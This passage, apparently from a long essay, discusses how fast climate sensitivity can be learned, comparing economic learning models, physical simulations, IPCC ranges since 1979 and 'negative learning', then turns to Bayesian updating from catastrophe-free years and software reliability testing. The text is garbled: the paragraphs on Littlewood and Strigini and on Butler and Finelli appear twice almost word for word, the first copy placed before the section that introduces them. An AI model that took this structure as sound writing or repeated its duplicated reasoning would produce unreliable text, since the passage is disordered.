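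This barely shows in the averages because the prior gives these cases little weight, with a probability of about 11 percent for a sensitivity of 5 °C or more and about 3 percent for 8.5 °C or more. An average of 15 years is a fair summary of what the planner should expect, but it is a poor guide to the worlds where an early warning would matter most.

### How much depends on a fast-warming planet

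A more serious problem with the short learning times is that the planet in the model reacts very quickly. With a at 0.65, the temperature closes 35 percent of the gap to its eventual level every year. Starting from 0.73 °C in 2005, it rises by more than 0.4 °C in five years even if greenhouse gas levels stay constant. The real planet has been warming by about 0.2 °C a decade. The model leaves out the slow warming of the deep ocean, so its planner gets much more information about the tail than the real record contains.

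Kelly and Tan checked this by adding an ocean layer. The average time to reject the tail rose from 9.0 to 15.8 years at the 99 percent level and from 14.6 to 24.4 years at the 99.9 percent level. These times are about 70 percent longer, though Kelly and Tan call them only slightly longer.

A second study suggests that the effect could be much larger. In *Active Learning and Optimal Climate Policy*, Hwang, Tol and Hofkes gave their planner the same prior for the feedback factor and almost the same noise, but their climate has an upper layer and a deep ocean, as in DICE, Nordhaus's integrated assessment model. Learning from temperature alone, their planner needs 51 years to halve the coefficient of variation of its estimate (the standard deviation divided by the mean). They report that Webster and colleagues found 60 to 70 years for the same reduction with a similar prior. In Kelly and Tan's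 model, the 95 percent interval shrinks by three quarters in the first five years, from 0.97–7.09 °C to 2.07–3.57 °C.

The two models also differ in how quickly the planner rules out the tail. When the true sensitivity is 2 °C, Kelly and Tan's planner rejects the tail at the 99 percent level in less than four years. With the same true value, the planner in Hwang and colleagues' model starts in 2005 and in 2055 still assigns a 4.2 percent probability to a sensitivity above 4.5 °C. The two planners begin with nearly the same beliefs, so most of the gap probably comes from how the models convert heating into temperature.

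So the claim that the tail disappears within a decade or two looks fragile. It is safer to say that it disappears well before learning is complete.

### Paying to learn faster

Hwang and colleagues mainly studied whether a planner should buy better data. In the other models, the planner gets one free temperature reading each year, with a fixed error. In theirs, the planner can spend money on weather stations, ships and buoys to reduce the measurement error in the global average.

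The planner invests about $340 billion in the first year, compared with the estimated total of roughly $450 million a year that the world was spending to run its temperature instruments in 2005. The spending shortens the halving time surprisingly little, from 51 years to 45.

The reason is that most of the noise comes from the weather. They put the standard deviation of natural variation at 0.08 °C and that of measurement error at 0.06 °C, so measurement error accounts for 36 percent of the total variance. More thermometers can reduce only that part, and eliminating it entirely would make each reading about 1.6 times as informative.

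The $340 billion figure depends on a threshold that the modellers chose, so it should not be taken literally. The planner stops investing once the variance from measurement error falls below that threshold. A threshold ten times higher cuts the first year's spending to $34 billion, and one ten times lower raises it to $3.4 trillion. The result still supports the claim that better information about the climate is worth far more than a few hundred million dollars a year. It also suggests that some of the money would be better spent on other kinds of evidence, such as reconstructions of past temperatures, which the model leaves out.

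### What learning does to today's policy

Kelly and Tan (2005) compared three planners. The first knows that the climate sensitivity is 2.76 °C. The second is uncertain and knows it will never learn more. The third is equally uncertain but expects to learn.

| Planner | Emissions in 2005, compared with certainty | Carbon tax per ton |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of 2.76 °C | – | about $37 |
| Uncertain, never learns | 38% lower | about $60 |
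| Uncertain, learns | 19% lower | about $46 |

Both uncertain planners cut emissions as insurance against a high climate sensitivity. Learning halves this insurance, because a planner that expects to learn the sensitivity can tighten its policy later if the value turns out to be high. If the true sensitivity is 2.76 °C, the learning planner also drops the insurance quickly. By 2020, its emissions are within 1.5 percent of the fully informed level, while the planner that never learns still emits 48 percent less.

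The halving assumes a rate of time preference of 5 percent a year, which is high for a problem that unfolds over centuries. At 3 percent, where the planner cares more about the future, emissions are 47 percent below their level under certainty without learning and 36 percent below it with learning, so learning removes only about a quarter of the extra cuts made as insurance. A patient planner would cut emissions deeply under most of the parameter values it might discover, so it gains less from finding out which one is true.

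Jensen and Traeger (2013), in *Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty & Learning*, found that uncertainty about climate sensitivity raises the optimal carbon tax by about 25 percent and lowers emissions by 15 percent. But learning made almost no difference. When they increased the weather noise until learning nearly stopped, today's optimal emissions hardly changed.

Part of the explanation may be that the prior put little probability on high sensitivities, which left little for learning to remove. For convenience, they gave the sensitivity itself a normal distribution, with a mean of 3 °C and a variance of up to 3. Even at the highest variance, the chance of a sensitivity above 8 °C is only 0.2 percent, compared with 6 percent under Roe and Baker's main assumptions. The normal distribution also gives a 4 percent chance that carbon dioxide cools the planet.

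*Structure, Shocks, and Speed*, a later version of Jensen and Traeger's work, identifies a further effect. A planner that learns expects its uncertainty to shrink, which lowers the tax it sets today. But it also knows that its best estimate will change, and an upward revision would raise the damage it expects in every later year. This possibility raises the tax. The balance between the two effects depends on how the modeller sets up the learning, and the paper shows that similar-looking models can lead to very different amounts of insurance.

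### Can policy correct course in time?

These results bear on a disagreement between Weitzman and Nordhaus. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman listed as an open question whether people could learn about a high climate sensitivity fast enough to correct course, given how slowly the climate responds. He was more definite in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011). There he grants that waiting to see would make sense for a pollutant that leaves the air quickly, such as sulfur dioxide, but carbon dioxide stays much longer. He cites calculations by Solomon and colleagues showing that if all emissions suddenly stopped, about 70 percent of the excess over the pre-industrial level would remain after a hundred years and about 40 percent after a thousand. From a peak of 800 parts per million, the concentration would fall to about 650 after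 a century and 500 after a millennium.

By contrast, Kelly and Tan report that Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, argues that severe climate change should show up in the data within about 50 years, which leaves time to bring greenhouse gas concentrations down.

Nordhaus had also argued that some of the tail could be ruled out without waiting. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) used 400,000 years of ice-core data to put a ceiling of about 12 °C on climate sensitivity. He treats the result as an upper limit because warming also releases carbon dioxide, which makes the method overstate the sensitivity. The ceiling removes the infinity in the dismal theorem, but it does little to support the argument about correcting course, because in Weitzman's illustrative fat-tailed distribution only 0.8 percent of the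 probability lies above 12 °C, while about 5 percent lies between 6 and 12 °C.

Kelly and Tan mostly agree with Nordhaus. In their test case, the true climate sensitivity is 5 °C. A fully informed planner would cut emissions by 52 percent immediately, while the learning planner starts with a cut of only 19 percent. The learning planner then sees more warming than it expected, tightens its policy, and gets to within about 1 percent of the informed planner's emissions in roughly 16 years. After that, it emits slightly less than the informed planner for decades to make up for its earlier excess emissions.

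This shows that the planner can correct course if learning is as fast as it is in the model, but it isn't strong evidence that learning is that fast. If the planner emits too much for 16 years, it has fairly little to undo. After 50 years, it would have much more. If emissions grew by 2 percent a year, the world would emit as much in those 50 years as in 85 years at today's rate.

Greenhouse gases above the pre-industrial level also disappear faster in the model than in Weitzman's figures. They decay by 0.83 percent a year, so 43 percent of an excess is left after a century and almost nothing after a thousand years. The model has no tipping points. Kelly and Tan acknowledge that irreversible changes would make the planner more cautious and reduce the value of learning, since the planner might not be able to undo an early mistake.

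Weitzman would also object to the assumed damages. He pointed out that 10 °C of warming reduces world output by only 19 percent in a standard model. Over two centuries, that is equivalent to the economy growing by 1.9 percent a year instead of 2 percent. In Kelly and Tan's model the loss at 10 °C is about 26 percent, so delay never causes a very large loss. But Hwang and colleagues tried a much steeper damage function, which Weitzman had proposed in 2012, and found that learning still greatly reduced the effect of the tail on the carbon tax. They assumed a true sensitivity of 3 °C, however, and note that fixing a single true value exaggerates the effect of learning.

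The simulations seem to leave the dispute open, because it depends on the speed of learning, which differs by decades between models. They are more useful as evidence against the extreme versions of each position. Even in Kelly and Tan's model, where learning is fast and carbon dioxide disappears relatively quickly, the planner cuts emissions by about a fifth right away rather than waiting to learn more.

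### Comparing the learning times

| Study | What the planner does not know | Standard of learning | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and Kolstad | Ocean heat capacity | Estimate statistically close to the truth (5% significance) | About 90 years |
| Leach | Persistence of warming and response to carbon | Within 5% of the truth at 95% confidence | Thousands of years |
| Kelly and Tan | Persistence of warming | Within 5% of the truth at 95% confidence | 64 years if the sensitivity is 2.76 °C, 106 if it is 5 °C |
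| Kelly and Tan | Persistence of warming | Reject values 1.5 °C above the estimate at 99.9% confidence | 7 years if the sensitivity is 2.76 °C, 16 if it is 5 °C |
| Hwang and colleagues | Feedback factor | Halve the coefficient of variation | 51 years, or 45 with paid-for observations |

Only the gap between the two rows for Kelly and Tan comes purely from the difference in standard, because both rows use the same planner, climate and data. Leach used the same strict standard as Kelly and Tan's first row, so his result of thousands of years comes mainly from the second unknown.

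The 51 years in the last row are harder to compare with the other results because they measure the time to halve the spread, a much weaker requirement than full learning. Kelly and Tan's planner meets a similar requirement within five years. Hwang and colleagues' planner would have taken far longer than 51 years to meet the strict standard, so the two models are further apart than the table suggests.

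## What future measurements could show, and what four decades did show

The economic models disagree about learning times largely because they simulate the planet's heat uptake differently. Physicists have run similar experiments that model the ocean more carefully, asking when an observer who sees only simulated measurements could recover the true climate sensitivity. Scientists have also published ranges for the real planet's climate sensitivity since 1979, so we can compare the simulated learning with more than forty years of actual learning.

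### Measuring a planet whose sensitivity is known

Urban and colleagues ran the experiment in 2014 with a simple model of the planet's energy balance. Their observer, who sees global temperature and ocean heat, needs data up to 2030 to tell a sensitivity of 1.5 °C from one of 3 °C. Separating 3 from 4.5 °C takes until 2040, and separating 4.5 from 6 °C takes until 2065. The ocean takes longer to respond when the sensitivity is high, so learning is slowest in the cases that would do the most damage.

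Urban and colleagues think these dates could be too early, because their observer has heat data for the whole ocean, whereas the floats that measure the real ocean mostly stay in its top two kilometres. They think the dates could also be too late, because the observer uses only simple global figures and ignores whatever regional detail might reveal.

A bigger worry is how much the observer is assumed to know at the start. Bauer and colleagues knew of no earlier study of learning speed that treated the deep ocean's heat capacity as uncertain, and every earlier study treated the amount of heating from carbon dioxide as known. Leach had already used an economic model to show how much a second unknown can slow learning.

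Bauer and colleagues therefore treated every parameter of their model as uncertain. The model has a surface layer and a deep ocean, and follows an intermediate emissions scenario in which carbon dioxide accumulates while aerosol pollution declines. Both trends should make learning easier, because the warming from carbon dioxide grows relative to weather variability and aerosol cooling masks less of it. The researchers adjusted the parameters of 500 copies of the model to fit simulated measurements, with a penalty for straying from the prior, and used the spread of the 500 results as the posterior.

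If the true sensitivity is 3 °C, where the prior is centred, measurements from 2020 to 2050 shrink the 5th to 95th percentile range by 42 percent for climate sensitivity and by 65 percent for the transient climate response. The range for warming in 2100 shrinks from 1.6 °C to about 0.5 °C, partly because 2100 is closer by then but largely because the observer knows the parameters better.

The results for climate sensitivity are much worse when the true value is about 5 °C than when it is low. Even with measurements up to 2100, the central estimate for the high value is 16 percent off, or about 0.8 °C, and the range is 2.9 °C wide. For the low value, the estimate is 7 percent off and the range is 1.2 °C wide. The central estimate of the transient response, by contrast, is within 1.5 percent of the truth by 2100 for every value that Bauer and colleagues tried.

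A range 2.9 °C wide could easily contain both 4.5 and 6 °C, which is hard to reconcile with being able to tell them apart by 2065. The two studies use different standards, but the extra unknowns in the later one are a likely reason their results differ.

Measurements can even leave the observer slightly less certain. Depending on the true sensitivity, the range in 2050 is 40 to 109 percent as wide as the prior's, and it narrows least when the sensitivity is high. We should expect this from the arithmetic of feedbacks, because surprisingly fast warming moves the observer's beliefs towards the stretched upper end of the range.

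### Why the deep ocean hides a high sensitivity

Bauer and colleagues trace the difference between the two measures to the ocean. Warming has a fast part, which follows the surface layer and takes about 10 years, and a slow part, which follows the deep ocean and takes about 200. Let F be the heating from doubled carbon dioxide, r the extra heat that escapes to space for each degree of warming, and g the heat that passes into the deep ocean for each degree by which the surface is warmer. Then, approximately,

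fast part = F / (r + g)

fast part + slow part = F / r

so the ratio of slow to fast warming is g/r. A high sensitivity means a small r, and therefore a larger share of slow warming.

With illustrative values of 4 watts per square metre for F and 1 watt per square metre per degree for g, a planet with a sensitivity of 3 °C has 1.7 °C of fast warming and 1.3 °C of slow warming, and one with a sensitivity of 5 °C has 2.2 °C and 2.8 °C. Their final warming differs by 2 °C, but the fast part accounts for only 0.5 °C of that difference. After 50 years of constant heating, the fast part is practically complete and the slow part has reached about 22 percent of its final size. Most of the evidence that would distinguish the two planets arrives after this century.

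In the full simulation, thirty years of measurements pin down the fast part but leave the slow part almost as uncertain as before. Learning would probably be even slower in reality, because Bauer and colleagues hold the feedbacks constant as the planet warms and expect that varying feedbacks would slow it.

### The official ranges since 1979

The 1979 committee, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, did not say how probable its range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C was. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013 and called it "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66 percent. The IPCC's lower bound had been higher in 2007, so its range widened between 2007 and 2013.

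The range narrowed in 2020, when 25 scientists published a joint review of all the evidence, *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues). They estimated the warming implied by the planet's behaviour in the first 150 years after a sudden increase in carbon dioxide. This is slightly lower than the full equilibrium value, for which their 66 percent range is 2.6 to 4.1 °C. The IPCC drew on their work in 2021.

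| Year | Assessment | Likely range (66 percent or more) | What it gives for the tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney committee | 1.5–4.5 °C, no probability stated | – |
| 2007 | IPCC | 2–4.5 °C | – |
| 2013 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5 °C | Less than 10% chance above 6 °C |
| 2020 | Sherwood and colleagues | 2.6–3.9 °C | 90% range of 2.3–4.7 °C |
| 2021 | IPCC | 2.5–4 °C | 90% range of 2–5 °C |

The likely range for climate sensitivity was as wide in 2013 as in 1979, then halved over the next eight years. Two thirds of the IPCC's narrowing came from raising the lower bound, so the estimate improved less at the upper end, which matters most for catastrophic risk. The IPCC has high confidence in its best estimate, its likely range and the lower end of its very likely range. It has only medium confidence in the upper end of the very likely range, 5 °C, and adds that a higher value "cannot be ruled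 out".

The IPCC's figures are also fairly coarse, because it rounded to the nearest half degree and placed the likely bounds about halfway between the best estimate and the very likely bounds.

### Which evidence did the narrowing

Sherwood and colleagues combined three kinds of evidence. The first is process studies, which use satellite observations and detailed cloud models to estimate each feedback separately, then add up the estimates. The second is the record of warming since the nineteenth century, compared with the heating that caused it. The third is ancient climates, which show how far the planet cooled or warmed when greenhouse gases and ice sheets were very different. To see how much each kind of evidence contributed, they repeated the calculation with one left out.

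| Evidence used | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.3 °C | 4.7 °C |
| Without the warming record | 2.0 °C | 4.6 °C |
| Without process studies | 2.0 °C | 5.2 °C |
| Without ancient climates | 2.2 °C | 6.4 °C |

Without the warming record, the 90 percent range would have been only 0.2 °C wider, and its upper end would have been slightly lower. The record helps exclude low values but not high ones. The best evidence against high values comes from the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, when the planet was 3 to 7 °C colder than before industrialization.

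None of the ancient periods is decisive alone. A sensitivity of 6 °C would require an ice age as cold as the coldest estimates, with ice sheets that reflected far less sunlight than most studies suggest. Sherwood and colleagues give 6 °C a likelihood of about 0.35 on this evidence, relative to 1 for the best-fitting sensitivity. They also used a warm period about three million years ago, when carbon dioxide was around 375 parts per million and the planet was perhaps 3 °C warmer than before industrialisation. The likelihood of 6 °C based on that period is about 0.4. Each result favours a moderate sensitivity by less than 3 to 1, but multiplying them gives roughly 7 to 1.

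Multiplying is legitimate only if the errors are independent, and Roe and Bauman objected to combined estimates on this ground. The ice-age and warm-period figures come mostly from different kinds of measurement. Sherwood and colleagues found one plausible source of shared error in two of their main lines of evidence, process studies and the warming record. The geographical pattern of warming affects both, so an error could push them in the same direction. Allowing for this changed the 90 percent range based on those two lines alone from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C. This modest change accounts only for an error they had thought of.

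The choice of prior still matters more, although additional evidence has weakened its influence. A uniform prior on sensitivity raises the 95th percentile from 4.7 to 5.7 °C, and the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C from 7 to about 18 percent. Leaving out process studies as well raises the 95th percentile to 6.9 °C.

Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from combining evidence, and little from waiting for more years of temperature data. Sherwood and colleagues also credit new analysis and understanding, which led them to combine evidence in a way the field had not been ready for. Annan and Hargreaves had combined several lines of evidence as early as 2006, and put the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C below 5 percent. The 2020 review is much more thorough, but it gives no lower a probability to such high values.

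Time did contribute in other ways. Satellites helped scientists rapidly improve their knowledge of cloud feedbacks in the years before the review, and the network of ocean floats has provided accurate estimates of the planet's energy imbalance only since about 2006. People had to build and pay for those instruments, so this learning did not come from waiting alone.

### Why more years of temperature did not lower the ceiling

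The warming record yields an estimate of sensitivity through a short calculation:

sensitivity = (heating from doubled CO₂ × warming so far) / (heating so far − energy imbalance)

The energy imbalance is the part of the heating that the planet has not yet responded to. The IPCC's central figures are 3.93 watts per square metre for a doubling of CO2, 1.03 °C of warming, 2.20 watts per square metre of heating and 0.59 watts per square metre of imbalance. These give a climate sensitivity of 2.5 °C, with a 90 percent range of 1.6 to 4.8 °C.

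This assumes that future warming will release heat to space as efficiently as past warming did. So far, the western tropical Pacific has warmed relatively fast, and warming there releases heat efficiently. The eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean, where feedbacks amplify warming, have warmed more slowly. Climate scientists expect these regions to catch up eventually, and call the resulting error the pattern effect.

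The size of the pattern effect is poorly known, which makes sensitivity uncertain because sensitivity is calculated by dividing by the extra heat the planet loses for each degree of warming. In the IPCC's central case, this heat loss is 1.56 watts per square metre per degree. If the pattern effect lowers it by 0.5, the sensitivity is 3.7 °C, and a reduction of 1 gives 7 °C. With all the uncertainties included, the IPCC gets a median of 3.5 °C and a 90 percent range of 1.7 to 13.8 °C. A smaller correction, based on climate models, gives 1.7 to 5.9 °C. Neither correction changes the lower end much.

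Extra years of data do little to reduce an error of this kind, because all the years share it. The choice of model can matter more than the length of the record. The IPCC compares a 2015 study by Johansson and colleagues, which used temperatures up to 2011, with a 2018 study by Skeie and colleagues, which used temperatures up to 2014. The first estimated climate sensitivity at 2.5 °C, with a range of 2.0 to 3.2 °C. The second estimated it at 1.9 °C, which is below that range.

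### When knowledge grows and the answer gets worse

The range for climate sensitivity estimated from the warming record widened as scientists learned more. In 2013, an estimate using data up to 2009 gave 2.0 °C, with a 90 percent range of 1.2 to 3.9 °C. Eight years later, the same basic method with a longer record gave a range of 1.6 to 4.8 °C, and allowing for the pattern effect raised the upper end to 13.8 °C. Sherwood and colleagues report that the range across climate models also widened, from 2.1 to 4.7 °C in the previous generation of the main international collection to 1.8 to 5.6 °C in the latest. According to the IPCC, better treatment of clouds outside the tropics accounts for some of the new high values.

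Hannart and colleagues call this "disconcerting learning". They derived general conditions under which it happens and argued in 2013 that climate sensitivity met them. Their argument has held up well as a description of single lines of evidence, but it was a poor forecast for the combined estimate, whose official range halved in width over the next eight years.

They connect it with negative learning, a term Oppenheimer and co-authors introduced in 2008 for beliefs that move away from the right answer as information comes in. Negative learning is more serious because people may grow more confident while their beliefs become less accurate.

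The ozone layer is a good example. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy ozone. As chemists improved their models of this process in the early 1980s, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual loss from about 16 percent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. In 1985 British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica every spring. The models had left out reactions on cloud particles in the polar stratosphere. Forecasts for the West Antarctic ice sheet and for energy use may have been wrong in similar ways.

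Negative learning can happen even when the learner applies Bayes' rule correctly. Take the learner from the earlier normal example, with a prior centred on 3 °C, a standard deviation of 1 °C, and readings with noise of 2 °C. Suppose the true sensitivity is 5 °C, but an effect she doesn't know about makes every reading 1.5 °C too low on average. At first she gives a 6.7 percent chance to values above 4.5 °C. If her readings average out as expected, this falls to 1.2 percent after 12 readings and to 0.002 percent after 60, so she becomes almost certain that a real danger does not exist. Correct updating can prevent this only if her model gives some probability to the truth.

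The pattern effect could have misled climate scientists in this way. One climate model that the IPCC discusses has a sensitivity of 5.0 °C, but the usual calculation applied to the model's own simulated history gives 1.8 °C.

Something like it may have happened on a small scale around 2013. *Learning about equilibrium climate sensitivity and transient climate response from observations* noted that several estimates had shifted lower when researchers included the latest decade, and warned that an incomplete model of natural variability could make such shifts misleading. The low estimates led the IPCC to reduce its lower bound that year. Carbon Brief's *A tail of climate sensitivity* (2013) also reported Annan's preference for a low sensitivity, which dates from the same year. The 2020 review, which he co-wrote, gives a 7 percent chance to values above 4.5 °C and less than 5 percent to values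 below 2 °C. Nobody knows the true value yet, so nobody can say for certain which shift was the mistake.

### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

The 2021 range has critics on more than one side. The blog post *The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate* (2025) describes an attack on the central estimate by a working group hired by the US Department of Energy. It also describes a growing literature that favours a value closer to 4 °C.

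The record heat of 2023 and 2024 has not settled how sensitive the climate is. Boardman (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, applied an established method to data that included those years and found a transient response of about 1.8 °C, compared with 1.7 °C in a similar 2020 study. Gyuleva, Fischer, Knutti and Sippel, in a preprint summarised by Connor (2026) in *Just when you thought it couldn’t get worse*, instead conclude that natural variability had been holding down surface warming and that earlier estimates of sensitivity were too low.

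The planet's energy imbalance is perhaps the most worrying new measurement. Forster (2026) reports that it has more than doubled since 1976–1995. *Constraints on Climate Change Stabilization Based on Observations of Earth* (Douville, 2026) calls the implications for climate projections unclear, because both the aerosol effect and the climate's response are uncertain. Cleaner air and a more sensitive climate could each help explain a growing imbalance, so the likelihood ratio between high and low climate sensitivity is closer to 1 than the size of the increase suggests.

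The same ambiguity affects older data. The climate scientist James Hansen, quoted by the newsletter writer justdean, bases his forecast of record heat in 2026 on a high climate sensitivity. He says this sensitivity implies that aerosol cooling was still growing between 1970 and 2005. If he is right about the aerosols, they offset some of the warming that a lower sensitivity estimate assumes never occurred.

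### How the simulated pace compares

Evidence against low climate sensitivity has accumulated faster than Urban and colleagues expected. They projected that observers could distinguish 1.5 °C from 3 °C by 2030, but by 2021 the IPCC already considered values below 1.6 °C extremely unlikely (less than 5 percent) from the warming record alone.

The high end looks much less promising. The date for telling 3 °C from 4.5 °C is 2040, fourteen years away, but in 2021 the IPCC judged that the warming record provided little information about the upper end. Telling them apart by 2040 would probably take both more data and a better understanding of the pattern effect, which the simulations left out.

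Kelly and Tan's economic model was considerably less accurate. When the true climate sensitivity is 2.76 °C, the model's planner rejects all values above 4.26 °C by about 2012. In 2020, Sherwood and colleagues still gave a 7 percent chance to values above 4.5 °C, even with evidence from ancient climates and process studies. The real sensitivity may be higher than 2.76 °C, but most of the discrepancy is probably because the model's planet warms quickly.

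In Bauer and colleagues' simulation, as in practice, low values are easier to exclude than high ones. The simulation also implies that more years of measurement should narrow the range for the transient response faster than the range for climate sensitivity, but the IPCC's likely ranges did not follow that pattern. Between 2013 and 2021, the range for the transient response went from 1.0–2.5 °C to 1.4–2.2 °C, a reduction of 47 percent, while the range for climate sensitivity shrank by 50 percent. The simulated observer learns only from temperature and ocean heat, whereas scientists made much of their progress on climate sensitivity using evidence from ice ages and clouds.

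In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers run a program for 1,000 hours without failure and want to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. One prior that allows this conclusion gave the program a 46 percent chance of lasting a million hours before the test, so the test raised the probability by only four percentage points.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found that evidence other than testing could strengthen the prior on a program's reliability, but not by much. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its projects, an observer who started with a uniform prior on its success rate should give the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next project fails. Mathematical proofs that a program is correct also help, but they apply to a formal description of the program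 and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

Butler and Finelli reached similar conclusions with classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993. They considered a target of one failure in a billion 10-hour missions, which implies an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Observing one failure would take an average of about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

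These test times are enormous because an hour without a failure provides so little information. Exposure to the danger plays no part, since a failure on a test bench harms nobody. Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a day in use, but testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test time falls from a million years to 1.3 years. They thought this was rarely possible for the systems they cared about, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and testers must also check whether each answer is right.

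AI systems are easier to copy and run quickly than aircraft control systems, so the exception may matter more for them. But Littlewood and Strigini stress that the method works only if the test inputs are representative of real use. Such inputs are hard to produce for a catastrophe that would depend on how a system behaves among people, institutions and other AI systems.

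## Learning about a catastrophe that has not happened

Climate scientists get new temperature readings every year, whether or not the planet is very sensitive to carbon dioxide. Nobody can take comparable readings for an event that can happen only once, such as the collapse of civilisation. Until it happens, researchers make the same observation every year, that it has not happened yet.

Years without a catastrophe are evidence of lower risk, because they are more probable in a safe world than in a dangerous one. But each year provides little evidence, and people usually have to live through the risk to collect it.

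### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose the catastrophe is impossible in a safe world, while in a dangerous world it has a constant hazard rate h, the chance per year that it happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The chance of getting through t years is 1 in the safe world and e^(−ht) in the dangerous one, so t quiet years have a likelihood ratio of e^(−ht). If p is the prior probability of the dangerous world, Bayes' rule gives

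posterior = p·e^(−ht) / (p·e^(−ht) + 1 − p)

With p at 10 percent and h at 5 percent a year, the probability of the dangerous world falls to 6.3 percent after 10 quiet years and to 1 percent after about 48. The wait is inversely proportional to the hazard rate, so reaching 1 percent would take 12 years at a hazard of 20 percent a year and 240 years at 1 percent a year.

Each quiet year in this example multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.05. In Kelly and Tan's climate model, a year of ordinary temperatures multiplied the odds that climate sensitivity was moderate rather than dangerous by about 1.9.

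### The price of learning by survival

Surviving for a time t cuts the odds of danger by a factor of k when e^(−ht) = 1/k, where h is the hazard rate. But e^(−ht) is also the learner's chance of surviving that long if the world is dangerous. In a dangerous world, she therefore has a 1 − 1/k chance of suffering the catastrophe before survival alone has cut the odds k-fold, whatever the hazard rate.

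Waiting without a catastrophe until the odds that a hazard is real have halved means running a 50 percent risk of catastrophe if it is real. Lowering the probability of the hazard from 10 percent to 1 percent cuts the odds elevenfold, from 1 to 9 down to 1 to 99, and means running a 91 percent risk. A higher hazard rate shortens the wait but does not change the total risk.

Across both worlds, the chance of a catastrophe during the 48-year wait is 9.1 percent, so she must live through most of the 10 percent risk that first worried her before she can be reassured. The chance has to be this high because her expected future belief must equal her present one. Her belief will fall to 1 percent if no catastrophe occurs and jump to 100 percent if one does, and these outcomes average to 10 percent only if the jump has a 9.1 percent chance.

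This calculation assumes that survival is her only evidence and that she can't reduce the hazard along the way. Tests in which failure does no harm would let her learn without risking the catastrophe. Engineers who certify critical software have such tests, but much of the difficulty remains.

### What zero failures can prove

The hazard rate h could take many values besides zero and 5 percent, and a long enough period without an event rules out the higher ones. The chance of no event in t years falls to 5 percent when h times t reaches about 3, so t years without an event rule out, at the 95 percent level, all rates above about 3/t. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty years without an event rule out rates above about 10 percent a year, and it takes about 300 years to rule out a rate of 1 percent.

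The method works well when the record is long. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied the same likelihood to the 200,000 years or more that *Homo sapiens* has existed. They concluded that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They add that these bounds do not apply to risks our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war.

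A Bayesian also needs a prior for the rate, h. The gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to h^(a−1)·e^(−bh), is a convenient choice. Its mean is a/b, and t years without a catastrophe lower it to a/(b + t). The prior therefore acts roughly like an earlier record of a events in b years.

A prior with a = 1 and b = 100 has a mean of 1 percent a year, which takes 100 quiet years to halve. A prior with a = 0.1 and b = 10 has the same mean but is much more spread out, with most of its probability on very low rates and a little on rates of 10 percent or more. Its mean halves in 10 quiet years, because they quickly lower the probability of the high rates that were raising it. How much a decade of safety should reassure people therefore depends heavily on the shape of their prior, even if they agree on the average risk.

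Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what failure-free testing shows about programs that control aircraft or trains. They started with a uniform prior over failure rates, to represent an observer with no useful prior knowledge. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

which is one half when t equals t₀. A clean record gives even odds of lasting as long again. If a regulator wants even odds that a program will run for a billion hours, someone has to test it for a billion hours first, or about 114,000 years.

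Observers can reach high confidence faster only if they start with high confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers test a program for 1,000 hours without a failure and want to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours. Under one prior that allows this conclusion, the program's chance of lasting that long was 46 percent before the test and 50 percent after it.

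They found that other kinds of evidence could strengthen the prior, but not by much. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its projects, an observer who started with a uniform prior on its success rate should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next one still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing. Mathematical proofs that a program is correct also help, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

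Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached similar conclusions in the same year using classical statistics. They considered a target of one failure in a billion 10-hour missions, which implies an average of 10 billion hours between failures. The first failure would take, on average, about 1.1 million years to appear with one copy of the system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

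These enormous times arise because an hour without a failure provides so little information. They have nothing to do with exposure to the danger, since a failure on a test bench harms nobody. Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a day in real use, but testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 1.3 years. They thought this was rarely possible for the systems they cared about, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and testers must also check whether each answer is right.

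AI systems are easier to copy and to run quickly than aircraft control systems, so the exception may matter more for them. But Littlewood and Strigini stress that the method works only if the test inputs are representative of real use. Such inputs are hard to produce for a catastrophe that would depend on how a system behaves among people, institutions and other AI systems.

### A century without a climate disaster

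*Carbon prices for the next hundred years* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2018) builds survival updating into a model of climate policy. The planner in the model knows how emissions affect temperature but does not know whether warming will ever trigger a severe and irreversible loss to the economy. The planner learns only by seeing whether the loss has occurred.

The planner initially believes there is an 80 percent chance that the loss will eventually come. If it is coming, it has an 8 percent chance of arriving in each decade. Gerlagh and Liski derived the initial belief from an earlier study of climate tipping points, and chose the 8 percent learning rate from near the top of the 2 to 10 percent range they found in the literature.

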